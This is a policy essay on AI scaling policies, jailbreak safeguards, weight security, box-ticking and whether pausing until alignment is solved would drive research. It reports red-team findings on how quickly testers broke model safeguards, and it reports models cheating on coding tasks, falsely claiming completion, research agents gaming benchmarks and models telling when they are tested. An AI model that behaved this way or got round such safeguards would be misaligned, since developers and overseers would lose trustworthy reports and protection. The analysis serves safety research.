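Overhead fell sharply, to about 1% of computing by Anthropic's estimate, and in a month-long trial on real traffic the final system flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests. The gain in strength is less certain because testers found so few serious attacks. If the final system were no stronger than the original, and serious attacks turned up at random, testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

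Skilled attackers have also kept pace with safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although this took considerable effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced an automated technique that it says can break even the best-defended systems. Anthropic may still have met its target, since ASL-3 asked for protection against people with realistic skills and resources, but these results show that a safeguard can satisfy a standard on one date and need more work a few months later. An exit condition that tested developers only once, when they asked to resume, would not detect weaknesses discovered afterwards.

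### A mixed result on security

The other half of ASL-3 was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights now needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and this access expired after a limited time. Company devices would run only approved software. By then 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% the standard had anticipated.

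Limits on outbound data were the most unusual measure. The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, so a cap on how fast data can leave the secure network makes them slow to steal. If the weights filled one terabyte and the cap were one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic's first version was preliminary, but to set any limit, its engineers had to find out how data was already leaving their systems, which helped them detect other problems.

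Karnofsky credits the policy with building up the security team faster, but he is more doubtful about how the team spent its time. It concentrated on a few measures that seemed especially important for ASL-3, above all the outbound limits, which he considers a reasonable bet. He worries that this left too little time for the many small, unglamorous improvements that protect a company against all kinds of intruders.

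Staff also disagreed about what the target was. Some thought ASL-3 required stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. Anthropic revised its wording on insiders in the month it activated ASL-3. Karnofsky believes the company probably met the easier version even without the outbound limits. If so, those limits, the best-known security measure of the ASL-3 effort, went beyond what the easier version required, and the people who built them may have been working towards a harder goal than the one Anthropic eventually claimed to have met.

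### What a named target leaves out

Any target that names some tasks makes the others less attractive. Suppose a security engineer has a free week. She could tighten the limit on outbound data, which someone will ask about in the next ASL-3 review, or fix how a dozen internal tools handle passwords, which nobody outside her team will hear about. The password fix might prevent more break-ins, but she is more likely to choose the data limit because it has a deadline and other people will check it.

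Jailbreak defences are uneven in a similar way. Anthropic built its first deployed filters to cover only biological weapons, although the threshold that triggered them also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's attacks on leading models, Davies said his team needed about five hours to break one unnamed model's protections against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break its protections against other harms.

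This gap does not prove that the biological work took effort away from anything else. Without a target, the company might have left every category at ten minutes. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, since a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. The evidence for displacement is better for security work, where Karnofsky saw a limited team choose some tasks over others, though this is one insider's impression.

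Alignment is the most important omission from a list of safeguards used as an exit condition. Alignment research would not bring a company closer to resuming development, so managers would have reason to move researchers to work on the listed safeguards.

### Other developers and outside testing

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some developers later built their own filters against biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) takes this as evidence that its policy influenced the industry.

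AISI's results provide some independent support for the claim that defences improved. Its testers broke one leading model's biological safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break those of another released six months later. AISI links the progress to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks and to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's filters and an OpenAI training method called Deliberative Alignment. It also found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attack. Safeguard strength seemed to depend mostly on the effort and resources a company put into it.

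That finding supports the part of the argument that the work was achievable for companies that chose to do it, but it gives little evidence of why they chose to. Davies reports that his team took about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about five hours to break others. Because AISI does not name the models, outsiders cannot check whether the companies with the most specific targets also had the strongest defences. AISI's testers eventually broke every system they tried.

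Outside testing has also grown. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years. AISI has looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and in Anthropic's filters, and has worked with both companies on fixes. It announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a new one with Microsoft in May 2026. Company targets probably helped, since a developer that has promised to withstand expert attack needs experts to test its safeguards. But AISI exists because the British government decided to fund it, so much of this growth might have occurred without any scaling policies.

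Capability thresholds have also created demand for better tests, but evaluators have struggled to produce tests that keep up with new models and give clear answers. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

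### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Most of the testimony that ASL-3 worked as a forcing function comes from Anthropic and its staff, who have reason to speak well of their own policy. Karnofsky's account deserves somewhat more weight than a company announcement because he led the rewrite that replaced the policy and criticises much of the old version, including its effect on ASL-4 preparations. Still, he concludes that targets should be ambitious but achievable, which is also the principle behind the new version he helped design. The footnote by Sharma and colleagues is useful because it was written in January 2025, more than a year before there was a rewrite to defend.

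Commercial motives explain the later fall in the cost of filters better than they explain the decision to build them. Few customers would pay more for a model that blocks weapons questions, and a filter that adds almost a quarter to computing costs and annoys biologists is unlikely to attract them. A company might still build one for fear of the scandal and lawsuits that would follow an attack planned with its model. But every developer had that reason for fear, including those whose models AISI could break in half an hour. Once Anthropic had decided to run filters on a large share of its traffic, it had a strong commercial reason to reduce their cost, with or without a target.

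Legal pressure is a weaker rival explanation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act call on developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but Karnofsky notes that regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. Anthropic also believes that voluntary policies like its own helped shape these rules. If so, the targets caused some of the legal pressure.

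Anthropic might have done this work without a target because many of its employees already wanted to, and this alternative explanation is the hardest to rule out. A target may have helped them win arguments with colleagues, but it would have achieved little if nobody had cared about the work. Karnofsky accepts much of this. He thinks such policies depend on employees who take them seriously, and that a company which adopted one only to look good would probably abandon it as soon as it became expensive. A government that imposed an achievable exit condition on every developer would be relying on the same effect in companies with far fewer such employees, so it would need inspections or penalties to compensate.

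## Box-ticking: meeting the letter of a safeguard target

Box-ticking means meeting the letter of a requirement without achieving its purpose. Achievable conditions are especially open to it, because a developer that expects to pass has a reason to look for the cheapest way of passing. It can do so in four ways:

- doing only the work that the condition lists;
- stopping once the work is good enough to pass;
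- reinterpreting or amending the requirement as the deadline approaches;
- writing documents that show compliance but find no faults.

People can do all of these things in good faith. An engineer who works through a checklist is doing her job, and so is a manager who moves staff off a project that has met its target.

### Doing only what the list requires

Suppose a company needs ten measures to protect a model's weights, each measure costs 10 units, and the exit condition lists six of them. The company can resume development after spending 60 units. The other four would cost another 40 units without ending the pause any sooner, but skipping them leaves gaps that a competent thief would look for.

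The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests of dangerous abilities every three months, but the company later found that this schedule pushed its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. In October 2024, Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Testers who leave these out can keep to the schedule and still underestimate the model, although Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

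One way to discourage box-ticking is to write the target as an outcome instead of a list. Anthropic did this for ASL-3 when it replaced many specific safeguards with overall standards. Unlisted work then counts if the outcome depends on it. But a standard such as "highly protected" is open to interpretation, so a company has more freedom to choose a convenient reading.

### Stopping at the pass mark

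A pass/fail condition does not reward a developer for exceeding the required level of safety. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if several stopgaps for missing ASL-3 safeguards met the safety criteria, the company would use the one that changed customers' experience least. This is a reasonable way to run a business, but it rules out choosing a stopgap because it is safer than the criteria require.

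The policy's security requirements also rose in steps. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job needed ASL-3 security. For research automation, the requirement rose again only when a model could help compress two years of average AI progress into one. A company could therefore meet the ASL-3 requirement at the first threshold and approach the second without strengthening security further.

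Better evidence of how people respond to a pass mark comes from schools. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied fifth-grade test scores in Chicago after two reforms, one by the school district in 1996 and one under a federal law in 2002. Both put great weight on the number of pupils who reached a set standard. A teacher with a few spare hours could raise that number by helping a child just below the standard, but not one far below or already above it. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not gain, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The standard varied between grades and years, and the results suggested that teachers shifted their attention to whichever pupils were close to it.

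Only part of the Chicago evidence applies to an exit condition. Chicago's schools could give up on their weakest pupils because they were judged on how many pupils passed, whereas Anthropic had to meet every ASL-3 criterion, including the hardest. Pupils who were already above the standard are a closer comparison, and the findings on them are mixed. Anthropic's record is also mixed, since its researchers kept strengthening their filters after ASL-3 took effect but also had a commercial reason to make them cheaper.

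### The change to ASL-3 security in May 2025

Suppose a company has met every part of a condition except one clause. Complying with the clause would take three more months, and each month of delay costs the company 20 units. Amending the clause would take a few meetings and save the company 60 units. The company is most tempted to amend it just before the deadline, when everything else is ready.

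Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 31 March 2025, promised controls against "most insider risk", meaning theft by the company's own staff, and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, in force from 14 May, excluded anyone who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or could request temporary access.

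Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so the company thought these employees added little to the risk. With models that could automate research, it worried mainly that the models themselves might sabotage its work, which does not depend on theft.

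Critics thought the change might be much larger than the company suggested. Anthropic had not published how many employees could request access, or explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If most technical staff qualified, the standard no longer covered most of the people best placed to steal the weights. The exclusion could also weaken protection against criminal gangs, which ASL-3 still covered, because they often get in by taking over an employee's account. The critics also disputed the company's reasons, arguing that as models become more valuable, thieves have more reason to steal them and a stolen copy could spread widely. A stolen model that could automate research might also help a less careful developer catch up.

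The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The public evidence doesn't settle this, because the company may, for example, have had temporary measures that met the old wording but cost too much to keep.

The approaching launch probably prompted the amendment. Anthropic had revised the same policy six weeks earlier without changing the footnote, and the reasons it gave for the amendment do not refer to anything that had happened since. But a deadline can prompt an honest correction, because people often notice that a rule is ambiguous only when they have to comply with it. Karnofsky's recollection that staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 covered such insiders fits that explanation. The policy let the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer resolve unintended ambiguities, with a clarification to follow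 in the next update.

Anthropic also eased other requirements around the time they applied. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The original policy had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before the company trained ASL-3 models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the later policy contained no such detailed evaluations. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying that the board had to approve every revision.

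Some revisions made the policy stricter, as when Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in 2024 and another for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. A list of amendments therefore proves little without knowing the reason for each. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credited the company with putting ASL-3 safeguards in place, but added that its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

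Anthropic could make all of these changes because it had written the rules itself. A developer under a government's exit condition could not change the wording, but it could still argue for a lenient reading of it.

### Documents that find no faults

A company that searches hard for weaknesses has to fix any it finds. Suppose a search costs 5 units and has a 30% chance of finding a fault that costs 50 units to repair. Searching then costs the company 20 units on average. If it doesn't search, a fault costs it nothing unless somebody else finds it, in which case the repairs, delay and embarrassment come to 200 units. Searching is then worthwhile only if outsiders have more than a one-in-three chance of finding a fault that exists. When the judges read only the company's own report, that chance is close to zero, so the company's costs are lowest when it has no faults to report.

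The best-known example of such a report comes from the Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire went back decades. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been the best chance to find those flaws.

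A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. British regulations introduced in 2002 required one for military aircraft. BAE Systems, which made the Nimrod, did most of the work on its safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the Nimrod review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

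Haddon-Cave found failures at every stage. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed XV230, and gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave believed proper care would have prevented the accident.

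In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" and listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. The writers set out to argue that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might fail. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the argument was any good. The crews and engineers who knew the Nimrod best had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also cites an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

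AI developers have borrowed the safety case method. Anthropic drew on it in 2024 when it revised how it judges its safeguards, and version 2.2 of its policy called for a report making an "affirmative case" that the company had met the standard. A report written to make that case can easily become the kind of one-sided argument that Haddon-Cave described. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, though, it said that it expected its first implementation to be imperfect, and disclosed that paid attackers and other testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks.

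The Nimrod case is indirect evidence about a pause, because the RAF kept flying the aircraft while the contractors wrote the safety case. If the RAF had grounded the fleet until someone signed it, the pressure to sign would have been greater. An AI company seeking to resume development would face that kind of pressure.

### Vague promises and false reassurance

Vague commitments make every kind of box-ticking easier. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies to examine how much the companies had promised. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which covered how each company would identify, analyse and reduce risks and organise its decisions about them. They published a score, with supporting quotations and reasons, for each of the 780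 pairs of company and criterion.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so every company could have promised much more by copying the others. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices would have scored 75%.

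All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown dangers. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so a company could keep these promises without doing anything. Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear justification.

New laws could make such wording more attractive. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by promising less in its framework.

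The scores show how much room companies have for box-ticking but don't measure how much of it they do. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They recorded whether a commitment was present but did not assess its quality. Their benchmark was also demanding, and the companies had never agreed to meet it. It came from earlier work by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study who had been criticising these policies since 2023.

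Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, argued that responsible scaling policies lacked basic parts of risk management, gave an overly optimistic picture, and let companies promise more than they delivered. He expected them to do more harm than good by default. On this view, a weak policy is worse than an obvious gap because people who feel reassured stop asking for something better. Campos objected to the word "responsible" because he thought a company could satisfy ASL-3 without ruling out a 1% risk of human extinction, and he suggested the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

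Paul Christiano defended the policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He agreed that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, but maintained that they reduced risk in the meantime. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended them more strongly in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas good scaling policies were concrete. When a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it.

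Hubinger was right that the 2023 policy stated a condition for pausing. But Anthropic withdrew the commitment in 2026, and Hubinger then said he had meant that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If his account is accurate, Campos was right that the policy gave some people false reassurance about a pause. Campos's prediction that such policies would do net harm is harder to support, because Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards and critics kept pressing for more.

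### Matching remedies to faults

Companies and reviewers have tried or proposed several remedies, and none of them works against all four kinds of box-ticking.

| Remedy | Works against | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Paying attackers to find weaknesses | Reports that find no faults; stopping at the pass mark, if the payments continue | Unlisted dangers; amendments |
| Outside review of the evidence | Reports that find no faults; convenient interpretations | Amendments made after the review |
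| Outside review of procedure | Skipped steps | Thorough paperwork with a weak argument |
| Publishing each amendment with reasons | Unnoticed amendments | Amendments the company is willing to defend |
| Regular re-approval | Stopping at the pass mark | Reports that find no faults |
| Involving the staff who run the system | Unlisted dangers; reports that find no faults | Amendments by senior managers |

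Paid attackers address the problem in the numerical example above, because they raise the chance that an outsider will find a fault the company has ignored. A company that expects this has good reason to look for the fault first. However, Anthropic gave the attackers in its prize programme test questions based on threats it had already identified. Because the attackers earn money by answering those questions, they have little reason to look for dangers the questions don't cover.

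The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers examine. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for a third-party review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Haddon-Cave had criticised military auditors for checking only procedure. Anthropic has since extended outside review to the substance of its risk reports. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on policy changes, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

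Publishing amendments takes little effort and makes criticism possible. Anthropic posts marked-up copies of many revisions, which let outsiders see exactly what had changed in the insider footnote. But its policy required the company only to publish a change before it took effect, with no minimum notice, so critics had little time to object before the launch of Opus 4.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards to be re-approved at least once a year. Such a rule gives a company a reason to keep working on its safeguards after they first pass. Its value depends on whether anyone repeats the tests, because a committee that only rereads last year's report will probably approve the safeguards again.

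Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with front-line crews and engineers playing a major part, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody started by assuming safety. This is compatible with calls for more outside review of AI companies, because writing a report and challenging it are separate jobs. People who work with a system every day know where it is weak. An engineer with access to model weights, for instance, can ask herself how she would steal them. After May 2025, Anthropic could meet ASL-3 even if she found a workable way to do it.

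Independence alone did not help with the Nimrod, because QinetiQ, the outside adviser, approved reports it had not read. An adviser typically earns the same fee whether or not it finds a fault, while an attacker in a prize programme is paid only for finding one.

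## The claim that "solve alignment first" would drive alignment research

Some people who favour a demanding exit condition think it would drive alignment research as well as stop companies building dangerous models. They argue that developers who could resume only after solving alignment would have a strong reason to move their money and best researchers onto the problem.

### Where the argument comes from

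Evan Hubinger made a version of this argument in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He thought careful engineers could already run reliable capability evaluations, which check whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. But nobody yet knew how to run good safety evaluations, which check whether the model would try. He wanted scaling policies to leave an explicit gap for safety evaluations of the most dangerous models. Researchers would later fill that gap with tests based on understanding how a model works inside, and governments would make those tests compulsory.

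A developer whose model might be able to take over would then have to pass such a test or stop scaling until someone solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of reverse-engineering a model's internal workings. Hubinger expected this to force "a reroute of resources from scaling to interpretability". He presented the story as one way things could go well and did not claim it was likely.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) made a similar case to American senators. He argued that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Because he considered "safe" too ill-defined to require yet, he proposed starting with proof that a system will not cross certain red lines, such as breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He wrote that an "important side-effect" would be more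 research by developers on making AI predictable and controllable. His rule covers release but not training, and meeting it would take much less than solving alignment.

The argument works only if all of the following are true:

1. Resuming development is worth a great deal to developers.
2. They have no cheaper way to resume.
3. More money and people would speed up alignment research.
4. Researchers can do the work during the pause.
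5. The judges would recognise a solution and let development resume.

If the reward is too small, the research doesn't happen but the pause continues. If the judges mistake a bad solution for a good one, the pause ends while the danger remains.

### The reward and the other ways out

Frontier developers want to keep building stronger models, but permission to do so is worth less to them the longer they expect to wait for it. In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky wrote that nobody could put a timeline on the necessary breakthroughs in alignment, and that even decades of hard work might not be enough. Companies discount distant profits, so one that shares Karnofsky's uncertainty might reasonably spend very little on alignment research to win that permission.

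Developers have even less incentive to solve alignment if they doubt that doing so would end the pause. Nora Belrose predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that lifting a pause would become a "culture war issue" with little connection to the state of safety research. A participant in the forum discussion *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* argued that politics would make it virtually impossible to end a pause and that developers would expect this. The discussion was casual and offered no evidence from past bans, but the reasoning about incentives is sound. A company has no commercial reason to pay for research if it expects the ban to continue whatever the researchers find. The Statement on Superintelligence is vulnerable to this problem because it requires strong public support, which no laboratory can produce, as well as scientific consensus.

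It is doubtful that companies would have no easier way out of a condition this hard, since they can lobby for a weaker one or move their work elsewhere. Hubinger relied on governments to close off some of these options. One reader who reviewed his post at the start of 2025 thought companies were unlikely to pause alone until they had reached a reasonable level of safety, and that the prospects for lasting regulation had worsened. Hubinger replied that government action was already the second step of his story. It was, but the predicted shift of resources therefore depends on a law that doesn't exist.

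### What extra money can buy

Some supporters of a long pause doubt that a bigger alignment budget would achieve much. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that even today's most brilliant people are not clever enough to solve alignment. They would use a pause to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced humans. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses their view in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development and expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a paused developer's spending on alignment would achieve little in the meantime.

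The best recent evidence that money helps comes from AI agents that do the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent read earlier research, wrote up a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single GPU (a specialised AI chip). A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on one another's methods, and continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours.

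For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety, given up to eight hours each, also proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

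An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting GPUs, and the human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so one hour of a researcher's pay would buy more than 37 hours of an agent's work. When Hubinger wrote in 2023, a company that wanted more alignment research had to find more alignment researchers, who were scarce. Now it can pay to run agents that do some of the work.

That work began with failures that people had already defined and benchmarks they had already built. AI systems are weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that human researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models chose similar topics to the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI,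 thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chances of success. AI ideas that did not appear in any human paper did worst. A paused developer could therefore use AI to do a huge amount of work on known failures, but it would still depend on human researchers to choose the approaches most likely to lead to a solution.

### Research without newer models

Belrose mainly objects that a pause would cut researchers off from the systems they most need to study. People make complex technology safe by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would confine researchers to models that, in her view, developers could already align quite well.

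Belrose's historical evidence is the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thinks this work achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas, and notes that MIRI has admitted that its efforts failed. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

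The comparison is weaker than it looks, because before 2020 the field was tiny and no company stood to gain billions from its results. Researchers also had almost nothing to test their ideas on, whereas a paused developer would keep its most capable models, which still misbehave in ways researchers could study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Belrose's remark that it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned does not apply to these models.

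Her objection is stronger for models that don't exist yet, because the most dangerous failures may appear only in systems more capable than the pause allows. Methods that transfer to a model 4.7 times larger are useful, but they reveal little about superintelligence. One response is to pause later, when researchers have better models to study, which Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* calls a "surgical pause". Another, suggested by Carlsmith, is to make restraint work like a scaling policy, with a new safety standard for each step up in capability and no assumption that anyone will solve alignment once and for all. Researchers would then regularly get newer models to study, but a series of smaller conditions would replace "solve alignment first".

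A pause also has to separate alignment research from the research it forbids. Belrose considered the two almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models better behaved and much more useful. She expected governments to vet safety research for its effects on capability, which would slow it as drug regulation slows medicine.

Carlsmith accepts that the line is hard to draw but regards alignment research as the main purpose of a pause. He wants the rules to explicitly allow this research, including by AI agents. He argues that human researchers are too few and too slow, and that governments may be able to enforce a worldwide pause for only a few years. The rules would therefore have to allow researchers capable models and enough computing power to run them.

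Some of this work would fit within even a strict limit on training. Half an hour on one GPU of the kind Chen and colleagues used is at most a few times 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or a few millionths of the ceiling in the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted. But the agents that designed those experiments ran on a frontier model, so a pause that also restricted the use of such models could end the research. That could make the exit condition hardest to meet under the version of a pause that looks safest.

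### Recognising a solution

If the research succeeds, someone still has to confirm it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people could easily get this wrong, even if no AI system deliberately sabotages the research.

Researchers cannot safely run the most direct test of a powerful model's alignment, which would be to put it in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. They must judge what this evidence implies about a stronger model, and experts can all make the same mistake. Later experiments tend to expose such errors in physics, but an error about alignment may come to light only after a company has deployed the model.

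Combining the evidence is also difficult. If three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, and they fail for unrelated reasons, such a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all three. If they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model can tell when researchers are testing it, the chance is one in ten. A report could therefore describe each result accurately and still understate the danger a hundredfold by assuming the tests fail independently.

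Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents that do research to make this worse. Developers train these agents partly on human approval, so their remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that human reviewers miss. Some will also be mistakes that no human would make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. The researchers chose the task because its results are easy to check, which is not true of alignment as a whole.

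An exit condition would add to the problem by rewarding any solution that convinced the judges, whether or not it worked. If judges wrongly accept one bad solution in ten, a developer that submits one has a 10% chance of being wrongly allowed to resume. If it submits ten, and the judges' errors are independent, the chance rises to 65%. So a condition that attracted more research would also produce more bad solutions for the judges to catch.

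Bowkis and colleagues show how this failure could happen but don't measure how likely it is. Research on better ways of judging might also advance during a pause, especially if the exit condition required it. But Hubinger's plan assumed researchers would have "clearly solved" safety evaluations by the time governments had to write them into law. Researchers would have to develop both the test and a system that passes it.

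### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The strongest precedent for requiring an industry to do something it doesn't know how to do is the regulation of car exhaust in the United States. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) recounts that American carmakers fitted a simple emissions device to cars sold in California in 1961 but did not look for others. In 1970 Congress required them to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No existing system could meet this technology-forcing rule, which left carmakers free to choose the technology. Industry leaders such as Lee Iacocca warned that it could "prevent continued production of automobiles".

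Congress included an "escape hatch", as the D.C. Circuit called it in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them despite good-faith efforts, and the National Academy of Sciences would study whether compliance was feasible. Five carmakers applied for a suspension in 1972. The EPA held three weeks of hearings and refused all five. After the court sent the case back, the agency granted the delay in 1973 and set interim limits. According to Time magazine, the EPA estimated that these limits would take California two-thirds of the way to the original requirements and the rest of the country halfway.

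Regulators struggled at first to find out what was feasible. *Establishing the State of the Art* explains that a 1969 legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions, so nobody knew how far the technology had come. The EPA found out through its own assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975. A body that had to rule on requests to end an AI pause might learn about alignment research the same way.

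More delays followed as carmakers campaigned for them, and in 1975 the White House added the health argument that the new catalytic converters produced sulphuric acid. The Wall Street Journal's *Panel in House Sets Compromise On Car Exhaust* reported that the final limits had already been delayed three times when a House subcommittee voted to postpone them again. Congress settled the dates in 1977.

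| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law (grams per mile) | First deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Took effect in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Took effect in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Congress relaxed the limit to 1.0 |

The catalytic converter made these cuts possible. The first versions, introduced on 1975 models, turned hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. By 1981 carmakers were fitting three-way converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides but need electronic control of the engine's mix of air and fuel. Companies outside the car industry, led by catalyst manufacturers, developed the core technology. The EPA later put the cost of a 90% cut at about $746 per car.

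The industry therefore met two of the three original limits, five and six years late. A 1990 law required a 60% cut in nitrogen oxides by 1994, which brought the limit down to the 0.4 grams Congress had first demanded for 1976. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues calculate in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that new American vehicles now emit over 99% less pollution per mile than new vehicles did when federal standards began in 1967.

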